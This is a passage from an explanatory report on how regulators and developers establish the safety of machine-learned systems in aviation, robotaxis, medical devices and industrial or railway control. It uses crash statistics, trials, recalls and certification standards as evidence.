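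There is little sign that EASA met that date. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific regulators in September 2026, EASA (2026) listed its recent work on AI, including the notice, the concept papers and MLEAP, but no approved product. It described AI that assists aircrew as something developers were exploring. EASA might have left out an approval granted under a special condition, but it would be strange to omit the first such approval from a paper meant to show other regulators how its approach works.

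More autonomous systems are much further off. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flying school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals before 2035 for Level 2 systems or for Level 3 systems that a person can override, and none before 2050 for Level 3 systems that nobody can override. Meanwhile, Ryan reports that the ten finalists in the competition for AI systems at EASA's September 2026 conference included a cockpit aid that helps crews compare options, a program that analyses safety reports and another that helps engineers with certification paperwork.

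### Duplicated work and black boxes

Bezzecchi and colleagues object mainly to having two sets of demands. A company that sells the same avionics in Europe and the United States may have to give one regulator evidence about its process and the other evidence about the finished model. They argue that this would raise costs enough to keep learned models out of aircraft, including models that could improve safety by spotting obstacles or finding casualties in bad weather. They want the regulators to run joint pilot projects and accept each other's findings under the existing US–EU safety agreement. Until then, they advise companies to build learned components that meet the stricter requirement on each point.

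They work for companies that would pay these costs, and they give no figures. The objection is still plausible, since the fuel savings from a low-criticality adviser may be too small to cover two novel certification programmes. The regulators share the goal of reducing duplication and have promised to make full use of the safety agreement. But accepting each other's findings is easier when both sides agree on what a finding should contain, and they don't yet agree, as the FAA's doubts about the draft standard show.

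EASA's answer to complaints about the burden, set out in its September 2026 paper, is that the effort should be proportionate to the risk and to how much people rely on the system, but that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations". EASA says it requires more than it does for conventional software because a model's performance depends on its data, its behaviour is hard to specify in full, a change of conditions can degrade its performance, and its users may trust it too much or too little. The paper also says that a tool used by an approved organisation may need no qualification if people fully and independently verify everything it produces.

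The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter limits than EASA. It told Halldale that systems are unsuitable for safety-critical use if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. It also wants human operators to remain the sole decision-makers and opposes giving AI even limited operational authority. Applied strictly, the first condition would exclude almost any neural network from safety-critical use, however good its test results, while the second would rule out most of Level 2. EASA asks instead that pilots understand a system's limits well enough to intervene. Collins's adviser could satisfy that requirement because a pilot can compare its suggestion with the flight plan and ignore it, even though nobody can follow the calculation through its weights.

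## How do carmakers and robotaxi operators argue that learned driving is safe?

Unlike airliners, driverless taxis already rely on learned models for tasks where a failure could kill someone, because nobody has found another way for a computer to recognise pedestrians well enough. Developers can't prove that a network will detect everyone in the road, so they offer a written safety argument and, increasingly, crash statistics. These statistics are now good evidence that Waymo, the largest US operator, has a lower rate of injury crashes than human drivers, but they don't yet show whether it has a lower rate of deaths.

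### Why perception had to be learned

Until about 2012, engineers chose the features that vision programs looked for. In 2005, Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs published a leading method for finding pedestrians. It divided an image into small cells and counted how many edges in each cell ran in each direction. The edges around a standing person's head, shoulders and legs form a fairly consistent pattern, which a simple classifier learned to recognise. Engineers could explain what the program measured, but a person crouching or carrying a large box might not fit the pattern.

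In the 2012 ImageNet contest, programs had five guesses at which of 1,000 categories the main object in a photograph belonged to. AlexNet, a neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, learned its features from 1.2 million labelled photographs and failed on 15.3% of the test images. The best entry with hand-designed features failed on 26.2%.

Pedestrian detection made the same shift a few years later. On the Caltech benchmark, which uses video from a car in Los Angeles, Dalal and Triggs's method missed about 68% of reasonably large and visible pedestrians, averaged over a range of false-alarm rates. Better hand-designed features reduced this to about 18% by 2015, and detectors using deep networks reached about 10% in 2016. Cars today combine many images with data from other sensors and do much better. But engineers still have no full specification to verify a pedestrian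 detector against.

### Modular and end-to-end driving

A modular system divides driving into stages. Perception produces a list of objects with their positions and speeds, prediction estimates where each will go, planning chooses a path, and control turns the path into steering and braking. Several stages may be learned, but engineers can read the output that each stage passes to the next. If the car fails to brake for a pedestrian, they can check whether the pedestrian was on the list.

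An end-to-end system uses one network to go from camera images to steering or a path. In 2016, Mariusz Bojarski and colleagues at Nvidia trained a network with about 250,000 parameters to steer from a single camera, using 72 hours of human driving. Good drivers rarely drift out of their lane, so the recordings contained few examples of how to recover. The team therefore added views from cameras mounted to the left and right, labelled with the steering that would bring the car back to the centre. They scored the result by charging six seconds for every human intervention:

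autonomy = 1 − (interventions × 6 seconds) / driving time

A typical road test scored about 98%, which sounds high but means one intervention every five minutes.

In 2024, Tesla replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city streets in its driver-assistance software with a network trained on video. Wayve, a British company, develops end-to-end software for carmakers including Nissan. Supporters of end-to-end driving argue that reducing a scene to a list of objects discards useful information, such as which way a pedestrian is looking, and that a single network can improve as a whole when it gets more data. Sutton makes a similar argument in *The Bitter Lesson*.

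Mobileye, an Israeli supplier, keeps more engineered structure in its system. It checks planned manoeuvres against written formulas for safe distances, and argues that developers shouldn't make a network learn a rule they can state. It also builds one perception system from cameras and another from radar and lidar, so that a car should miss an object only if both systems do. But heavy rain could impair both, so their misses may not be independent.

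Waymo has moved towards a position between modular and end-to-end design. It now describes a large model that it can train as a whole, but the model still outputs objects and road layout, and a separate component checks its planned paths. Nvidia similarly runs an end-to-end model alongside a conventional safety system. Almost every developer now uses learned planning to some extent, so they mainly disagree about how many readable outputs and independent checks to keep. Readable outputs make errors easier to diagnose, but the car can still do something dangerous even when every stage passes its own tests.

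### Four standards

ISO 26262, first published in 2011 by the International Organization for Standardization, covers faults such as a broken camera or a programming mistake. Engineers rate each dangerous failure for severity (up to 3), how often the car is in a situation where the failure matters (up to 4) and how hard it is for people to avoid the harm (up to 3). The sum of the three scores sets the assurance level, from A for a total of 7 to D, the strictest, for a total of 10.

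Suppose a fault stops a car from braking automatically for pedestrians. Severity and exposure might both get the maximum rating. If an attentive driver can usually brake in time, the third rating might be 1, for a total of 8 and level B. A robotaxi has no driver, so the third rating is 3 and the total is 10, which means level D. At that level, the standard's target is less than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours. The standard also strongly recommends MC/DC coverage, which is as poorly suited to neural networks here as it is in aviation.

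A network can also miss a pedestrian in low sun when nothing has broken. ISO 21448 (2022) covers such hazards. Developers look for conditions that trigger them, then improve the system or exclude those conditions from its operational domain. They also have to look for hazards nobody has thought of. Statisticians can estimate how many remain from those that have appeared only once:

chance of a new kind of hazard per mile ≈ kinds seen exactly once / miles driven

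If testers find 40 kinds of hazard in a million miles of driving, and see eight of those kinds only once, the next new kind should appear after about 125,000 more miles. That estimate holds only if the later driving is similar to the test driving.

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds guidance for machine learning. Like EASA's learning assurance, it calls for evidence about the data, the trained model and its performance in service. It leaves developers to decide and justify what error rate is acceptable.

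UL 4600, which the American standards organisation UL published in 2020, covers the whole safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The standard contains long lists of hazards and weaknesses that developers must either address or justify ignoring. It also calls for measurements that would show if a claim in the safety case became false once the system was in service. It doesn't set a maximum crash rate, and US federal law doesn't require companies to follow any of these four standards.

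### Part of a safety case for pedestrians

Suppose a robotaxi drives at up to 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, on dry city streets. With a half-second delay and braking at 6 m/s², it needs up to 23 metres to stop. Its developers might claim that it will stop for any pedestrian in its path who is visible from 30 metres away. They could support the claim as follows.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Most relevant standard |
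|---|---|---|
| Detection at 30 metres leaves enough room | Braking calculation and track tests | ISO 21448 |
| The network detects the pedestrian by then | No misses in 30,000 independent encounters | ISO/PAS 8800 |
| The encounters represent the operational domain | Counts by lighting, clothing, posture and mobility aids | ISO/PAS 8800 |
| No single hardware fault prevents detection | Fault tree and tests with sensors disconnected | ISO 26262 |
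| Misses stay rare in service | Regular comparison of camera detections with lidar | UL 4600 |

The rule of three puts the miss rate in the second row below one in 10,000 encounters, with 95% confidence. If the fleet has 100,000 such encounters a day, it could still have up to ten misses a day. The developers would therefore need to show that another system, such as lidar, catches most of the network's misses.

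### Waymo's crash rates

A safety case predicts how a car will perform, which can be checked against crash records. The latest peer-reviewed comparison, by Waymo's own researchers, is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). It covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, and uses police records for human drivers in the same places and on the same types of road. Waymo's cars had injury crashes at intersections 96% less often than the human drivers did (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%).

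Waymo has since applied similar methods to 271.3 million miles. Its cars had 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 95%. These figures imply that Waymo's cars had three such crashes and human drivers would have had about 58. A count of three could plausibly come from a true average of anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8, so if the human rate is right, the reduction is between about 85% and 99%.

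The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers, published an independent comparison in July 2026. Companies had to report even trivial contacts to the federal government, while people often don't report real crashes to the police. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, therefore read the descriptions of hundreds of incidents and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Of the 736 crashes they kept across all companies, only 22% met that test, even counting the doubtful ones. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64.

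| Comparison | Driverless miles | Type of crash | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million | Serious injury or death | 85% | 39–99% |
| Waymo's update | 271.3 million | Serious injury or death | 95% | 85–99% |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Police-reportable | 68% | 60–75% |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Any injury | 81% | 68–89% |

The size of the reduction depends heavily on the human baseline. For San Francisco, Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS found 1.27. Waymo adds crashes that people probably didn't report, which raises its figure by nearly half, and gives more weight to the busy areas where its cars drive most. The IIHS team used the whole urban area and made neither adjustment. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that dividing crashes by miles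 isn't enough if the places and driving conditions differ. Waymo had fewer injury crashes in San Francisco than human drivers under both baselines, 90% fewer by its own figures and 76% fewer by the IIHS's.

Empty cars explain some of the reduction in injuries, because they have nobody inside to injure. In the institute's study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty. But Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag inflated in any vehicle, and its own airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside.

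The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers in old cars. It is the right baseline for judging whether robotaxis make today's roads safer, but beating it doesn't show that they drive as well as a sober, attentive person. An insurance study by Swiss Re and Waymo partly addressed this by using drivers of newer cars as the baseline. According to Waymo, its cars still had 90% fewer injury claims than those drivers over 25 million miles.

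These results apply only to Waymo. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that companies must report crashes but not mileage, and that only Waymo publishes its driverless miles. Researchers can compare the types of crashes other operators have, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does, but they can't calculate those operators' crashes per mile. The Waymo results also exclude freeways, where the company has more recently had trouble.

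### What the figures show about deaths

Waymo's total is close to the 275 million miles that a fleet would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that it matches the human death rate. But its cars have been in fatal crashes, including one in San Francisco in January 2025, when a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. The comparisons count crashes regardless of who caused them.

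In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about one fatal crash during the study. They were in none, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would also have been in none about a third of the time. Over 271.3 million miles, the expected number rises to six. Even a total of only two would not rule out chance, because a fleet with the human crash rate would be in two or fewer about 6% of the time.

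Waymo says it has driven too few miles to report a separate result on deaths. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher who led the drafting of UL 4600, said in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that the fleet would need a billion miles. Human drivers would have about 22 fatal crashes over that distance, enough for a large reduction to be obvious.

Simulation provides indirect evidence. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed fatal crashes and replaced a driver responding to someone else's mistake with Waymo's software. In the 16 conflicts it entered, the software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 84% for a model of an alert, sober human. The fall in serious-injury crashes also makes fewer deaths likely. But reconstructions of human crashes can't reveal deadly mistakes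 that only a robotaxi would make.

### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was then travelling at about 44 mph (19.7 m/s), so she was about 110 metres away. Braking at 6 m/s², the car could have stopped in 32 metres.

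The perception system classified her as a vehicle, then switched several times between categories including "other" and "bicycle". Each time the category changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it did not detect that she was crossing the road. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crossing. The software detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, but it did not brake for another second because Uber had added a delay to prevent false alarms from causing sudden stops.

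Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving and relied on a human operator to intervene. The operator was looking at a phone. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and inadequate safety culture among the contributing factors.

The unstable classification was a failure of perception, but it did not have to lead to a death. A program that kept the object's earlier positions could have predicted a collision without knowing what the object was. The requirements left out a common human behaviour, and the organisation had removed or weakened the protections that might have compensated. Better training data alone would not have fixed those problems.

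### Waymo and the school buses

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, Waymo's cars started driving on too soon after stopping for these buses. Waymo explained the behavior in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator.

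Waymo's cars already had a feature meant to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A new software release changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. As a result, the software could determine that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way and should move. Police issued 12 citations, and no collisions occurred. Waymo's engineers identified the problem in October and updated the cars between 5 and 17 November so that staying stopped for a school bus took priority over keeping out of the way. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles.

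The change in prediction triggered the problem, but it is unclear from the filing whether the new predictions were wrong. The more basic mistake was that the requirements didn't specify which of two sensible rules should take priority. Waymo also missed in testing that the update affected a situation it wasn't meant to change. Because the system had identifiable parts, engineers could trace the behaviour to one of them and correct the priority directly. With a single end-to-end network, they might have had to retrain it and check for new side effects.

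The repair didn't end the incidents. In January 2026, a Waymo stopped for a school bus in Austin and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five human drivers also passed the bus. The board has not yet determined a probable cause, but the immediate error was the remote worker's.

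In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's software fix was adequate. Most of the incidents it is examining happened after Waymo said it had finished the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March.

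Road closures have caused similar trouble. Waymo recalled its cars in June 2026 after some had driven past closure signs into freeway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. In late November it issued another recall, of 4,488 cars, for driving into closed freeway lanes and failing to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Crash statistics would not have revealed the school-bus problem, since no car hit anyone, so a fleet can have an excellent injury record while repeatedly doing something that could kill a child.

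### Approval before or after sale

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Federal standards cover equipment such as brakes and lights, but none requires a test of how well an automated system drives. NHTSA can investigate a defect and require a recall once cars are on the road, and states can require their own permits. In November 2026, California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

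In Europe, an approval authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. The European Union has had rules for approving fully automated vehicles since 2022, which initially covered up to 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first worldwide rules, in two versions because countries belong to different treaties.

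A UN Regulation covers cars, buses and lorries in countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals, but it is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) received the text on 28 July and treats it as adopted unless enough countries object within six months of being notified, so it can come into force in late January 2027 at the earliest. A separate Global Technical Regulation also suits countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, such as the United States. The law firm Sidley (2026) explains that this regulation takes effect only through each country's own rulemaking.

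The Global Technical Regulation requires a safety management system, a safety case, monitoring after release, and tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). Manufacturers must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026), which leaves room for judgement about how much evidence is enough. The FIA, the international motoring federation, called the rules a beginning rather than a definitive validation of the technology (*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, 2026).

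Approval before sale would probably have exposed some of Uber's weaknesses, because an assessor reading a safety case could have asked what the car did about people who cross between junctions. It might not have prevented the school-bus incidents, which began with an update to a service that had been running for years. Waymo hadn't realised that the update would affect how its cars treated buses. To catch the problem, an authority would have had to review every significant release, which might also have delayed the repair. Under the US system, Waymo updated its whole fleet within eight weeks of the first known incident, but until then it was in effect testing the software on its passengers and the children around those buses.

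## Why has medicine admitted learned devices faster than railways, nuclear plants and factories?

The FDA has authorised more than 1,600 medical devices that use AI, while the main international standard for industrial safety systems advises against using AI in functions with stricter safety requirements. Much of the difference arises because researchers can measure how often a diagnostic device is wrong in a trial, but a railway signal or a reactor shutdown system must fail so rarely that no trial would be long enough to measure its failure rate. This is only part of the explanation, because US law lets manufacturers sell most AI medical devices without a trial.

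### Two generations of mammography software

In 1998, the FDA approved computer-aided detection software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms (breast X-rays). Its developers decided what it should look for, such as clusters of tiny calcium deposits and masses with lines radiating from them. A radiologist looked at each mark and decided whether the woman needed further tests.

The software did well in laboratory tests on selected images. By 2008, radiologists used it for 74% of screening mammograms under Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. But at seven US facilities that adopted it between 1998 and 2002, the share of women without cancer who had a false alarm rose from 9.8% to 12.8% and biopsies rose by about 20%, while the number of cancers found hardly changed.

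*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared 495,818 mammograms that radiologists read with detection software and 129,807 read without it. Accuracy was no better with the software on any measure. The 107 radiologists who worked both ways found 83.3% of cancers with the software and 89.6% without it, though the researchers advise caution about this smaller comparison. False marks may partly explain these results. Even on the most optimistic estimate of its benefits, the software would have made 2,000 to 4,000 false marks for each extra cancer it helped to find.

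Newer programs use deep learning, so they learn their features from labelled mammograms. A Swedish trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested one of them, Transpara, by randomly assigning 105,934 women to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is usual in Sweden. In the other, Transpara first estimated the risk of cancer. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that one radiologist read the low- and intermediate-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones, with Transpara's findings to help them.

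This arrangement cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses. The table compares MASAI with the study by Lehman and colleagues. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening finds, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it correctly clears.

| Measure | US clinics, no software | US clinics, older software | MASAI, two radiologists | MASAI, with AI |
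|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Sensitivity | 87.3% | 85.3% | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity | 91.4% | 91.6% | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Only comparisons within each study are fair. The Swedish researchers, for example, followed women for longer, so more of the missed cancers had time to appear.

MASAI's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Before the trial, the team had decided to accept AI-supported reading if the results ruled out an increase of more than 20%. The interval's upper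 limit, an 18% increase, narrowly met that criterion, but the result does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. The rates correspond to about 82 and 93 cases, a difference of 11, and chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 13.

AI-supported screening also found about 75 more cancers than standard screening, while interval cancers fell by only about 11. Some of these extra cancers would probably have appeared later, but others might never have caused symptoms, in which case the women had treatment they didn't need. An expert panel argues in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* that the extra cancers were mostly small, invasive and confined to the breast, which suggests a real benefit. Sánchez points out that MASAI measured neither such overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer. Later screening rounds could help settle this, because finding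 cancers earlier should leave fewer to find next time.

MASAI is good evidence that this network, used in this way, lets radiologists find more cancers with much less reading. But the two studies don't prove that learned features caused the improvement, because MASAI also changed how radiologists divided their work and the US study was not randomised.

### Measured outcomes instead of a mechanism

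Nobody had to explain Transpara's weights to reach that conclusion. Medicine has long accepted treatments on the same basis. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before the pharmacologist John Vane explained in 1971 how it works, and researchers still don't fully understand general anaesthesia.

Doctors have also learned not to rely on a convincing mechanism. In the 1980s, they gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats are a warning sign of sudden death. The drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but in a randomised trial of two of them, encainide and flecainide, 63 of 755 patients taking a drug died, compared with 26 of 743 taking a placebo.

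Randomisation makes this kind of evidence possible. If chance alone decides who gets a treatment, large groups should be alike in age, health and everything else that affects the outcome, including factors nobody has thought of. A big enough difference in outcomes must then come from the treatment, regardless of how the treatment works.

A trial can compare outcomes only if they are common enough to count. The MASAI trial needed more than 100,000 women to compare outcomes that affect fewer than two in 1,000.

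A trial result is also an average over the people and equipment in the trial. MASAI can't show how the network would perform under distribution shift, such as with a different kind of X-ray machine or in a population with different rates of cancer.

### Clearance by similarity

US regulation of devices is less demanding than the principle suggests. In September 2026, the FDA's list contained 1,614 AI-enabled devices, 1,230 of them for radiology, according to *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026). Manufacturers reached the market by three routes.

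| Route | What the manufacturer must show | AI devices |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | The device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale | 1,553 |
| De Novo | A new type of low- or moderate-risk device is safe and effective | 40 |
| Premarket approval | A high-risk device is safe and effective, with clinical evidence | 21 |

More than 96% of the devices took the 510(k) route. The manufacturer chooses an earlier device, called the predicate, and shows that the new one has the same purpose and is as safe and effective. The manufacturer can often show this with laboratory tests or a comparison on stored images, without a new clinical trial. The predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with a still older device.

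Small losses could build up along such a chain. If each comparison is too small to detect a fall of two percentage points in sensitivity, sensitivity could drop from 90% to 80% over five generations even though every device passed. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) add in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* that the rules don't stop a manufacturer from using a voluntarily recalled device as a predicate.

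Mesko reports that none of the authorised devices uses generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. A model that can answer any medical question has no obvious predicate, and nobody can list all its possible outputs for testing. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked in a discussion paper how it should assess the risks of such devices, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

### Updates agreed in advance

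Aviation regulators want each model frozen and treat a retrained version as a controlled change. The FDA also reviews a specific version of a device, but a manufacturer can use a predetermined change control plan to get permission for future updates at the same time. The FDA describes these plans in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

Suppose a company sells mammography software and expects to retrain it for a new X-ray machine. Its plan would have three parts:

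- A description of the change, here retraining the network to read images from the new machine.
- A protocol for making and testing it. The company might promise to test the new version on images it kept out of training and to release it only if sensitivity is at least 80% and specificity at least 95%.
- An assessment of benefits and risks, including the risk that the retrained network will do worse on images from older machines.

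The company can release the new version without another application if it passes, and otherwise keeps selling the old one. In the 2024 version of its guidance, the FDA divides the protocol into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. The company therefore has to specify each of these before it sees any results, which makes it harder to choose a test afterwards that favours the new version.

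Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022. Changes to high-risk devices normally require a supplementary application, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, an update doesn't need one if it follows the plan and the device remains safe and effective. The FDA's guidance on the plans is not binding.

Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that most manufacturers of AI devices don't use change plans, which the study's researchers called a missed opportunity. A plan is useful only to a company that can predict its updates and knows how to test them. Even then, a retrained network may do worse in a situation the planned tests don't cover.

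### Clinical testing and recalls

Windecker and colleagues examined the public summaries of all 903 AI devices on the FDA's list in August 2024. The summaries reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices (56%), stated that there had been none for 218 (24%), and didn't specify for the other 180. Only 12 of the 505 studies were randomised. Another 41 followed patients forward in time without randomisation, 193 used existing records or images, and the summaries didn't give the design of the rest. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* found that a similar share of orthopaedic devices, 22.8%, had no clinical testing.

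A later and more critical paper, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026), linked only 34 of 1,357 devices to registered trials. Three of those trials had a main outcome that matters directly to patients, such as survival or serious illness, while most of the others measured diagnostic accuracy. The count probably misses some evidence, because the team found trial registrations through links in the FDA's summaries and could have overlooked independent trials that began after clearance.

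If thin evidence lets bad devices through, devices without reported clinical validation should be recalled more often. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for these devices, after adjustment for company type, specialty and period of clearance. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the 950 AI devices studied, some several times. Of the 182 recalls, 109 involved diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the rate for 510(k) devices in general.

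*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers the same 903 devices that Windecker and colleagues studied and reports a similar pattern in the raw figures.

| Group of devices | Number | Share recalled |
|---|---|---|
| With a reported clinical study | 505 | 2.6% |
| With no clinical study | 218 | 7.8% |
| Study status not given | 180 | 7.2% |
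| Software only | 664 | 2.1% |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 12.1% |

The difference in recall rates between tested and untested devices shrank once Ren and colleagues accounted for other characteristics. For one typical kind of radiology device, they estimated a 3.7% chance of recall within a year with a clinical study and 4.9% without one. Both estimates are very uncertain, with ranges of roughly 1–13% and 2–17%. Whether a device included hardware predicted recall better than whether it had a clinical study, which suggests that many recalls have little to do with a learned model. Problems with how people used the devices were also common in recalls.

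Recalls are a poor measure of diagnostic errors. Users will notice if a scanner overheats, but if software misses slightly more tumours than its manufacturer promised, each radiologist sees only a few of the misses and may not connect them.

### Is the evidence too thin?

Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that the FDA's clearances have outpaced clinical validation. A new drug needs evidence from trials in patients, while a manufacturer can sell a diagnostic network on the grounds that it resembles an earlier one. They cite a model that hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In an independent evaluation, it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all patients in hospital. Hospitals had adopted that model without FDA clearance, but the FDA's public summaries of cleared devices often contain too little information to rule out a similar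 failure.

The FDA, quoted in AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices*, says every listed device has met the requirements that apply to it. These include a review of the device's overall safety and effectiveness, and of whether the manufacturer's studies were diverse enough for the intended use. Abulibdeh and colleagues accept that missing publications don't prove weak oversight, because the FDA also monitors devices in ways that aren't public.

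A second defence is that many of these devices do modest tasks. If a program measures the volume of a heart chamber, the manufacturer can compare its measurements with those of specialists, and a doctor can repeat any that look wrong. For such a program, a trial that measured deaths would be wasteful. Even the MASAI trial, with more than 100,000 women, wasn't designed to measure deaths.

This defence is reasonable for measurements that doctors can easily check. It is weaker for software that sets the order in which doctors see patients or selects images for a second reader, because a doctor may never look closely at a case the software ranks as low risk. The heart drugs improved a measurement that everyone expected to matter, and patients died. Better accuracy on stored images is likewise only an indirect sign that patients will benefit.

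### Industries that want the argument first

Engineers in factories, chemical plants and railways work in a different tradition, in which they must argue that a safety system is adequate before anyone depends on it. IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems, grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. The car standard ISO 26262 is adapted from it. The table gives the failure-rate limits for functions that work continuously, and how long one system would have to run without a failure to show that it meets each limit by the rule of three.

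| Level | Dangerous failures allowed | Failure-free running needed | Advice on AI for correcting faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Fewer than 1 in 100,000 hours | 34 years | None for or against |
| SIL 2 | Fewer than 1 in 1 million hours | 340 years | Not recommended |
| SIL 3 | Fewer than 1 in 10 million hours | 3,400 years | Not recommended |
| SIL 4 | Fewer than 1 in 100 million hours | 34,000 years | Not recommended |

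The last column comes from the standard's 2010 edition, which predates modern deep learning. It refers only to AI software that works out how to respond to a fault, but engineers often treat it as a warning about AI in general. A developer can still use a "not recommended" technique after explaining why and getting the independent assessor's agreement. That is difficult with a neural network, because the standard's other recommendations rely on engineers being able to trace and review the design.

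ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from January 2024, offers a less blunt approach. It sorts AI technologies into three classes:

- Class I covers technology that engineers can develop and review with existing safety standards. A network small enough for a complete proof might qualify.
- Class II covers technology that existing standards don't fully fit, but for which engineers can identify other methods that provide the missing evidence, such as extra tests and a runtime monitor.
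- Class III covers technology for which nobody can yet identify adequate methods.

The report also considers what the AI does. If a factory press has an emergency stop, a network that decides when to trigger it is part of the safety function. One that helps engineers write the stop's software affects safety only through their work, and one that schedules the press might affect it indirectly by causing more emergency stops. A network that analyses sales figures on a separate computer has no effect on safety. The same network could therefore be acceptable in one role and unacceptable in another. The report contains guidance but no requirements, so a manufacturer can't get a product certified to it. ISO and IEC have started work on a successor, TS 22440, that is meant to add requirements.

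### Trains that have to see a kilometre ahead

The 2011 European standard for railway control and protection software, EN 50128, was even stricter and advised against using AI to correct faults at any safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. EN 50716 replaced it in 2023 and still grades software by these levels.

Railways have also had less need for learned perception than cars. Signalling systems detect trains electrically and keep them apart with fixed logic that engineers can check exhaustively. Many driverless metros run on closed tracks, often with platform doors, so their trains don't have to recognise a person on the line. On ordinary railways, which have level crossings, animals and trespassers, the driver keeps watch.

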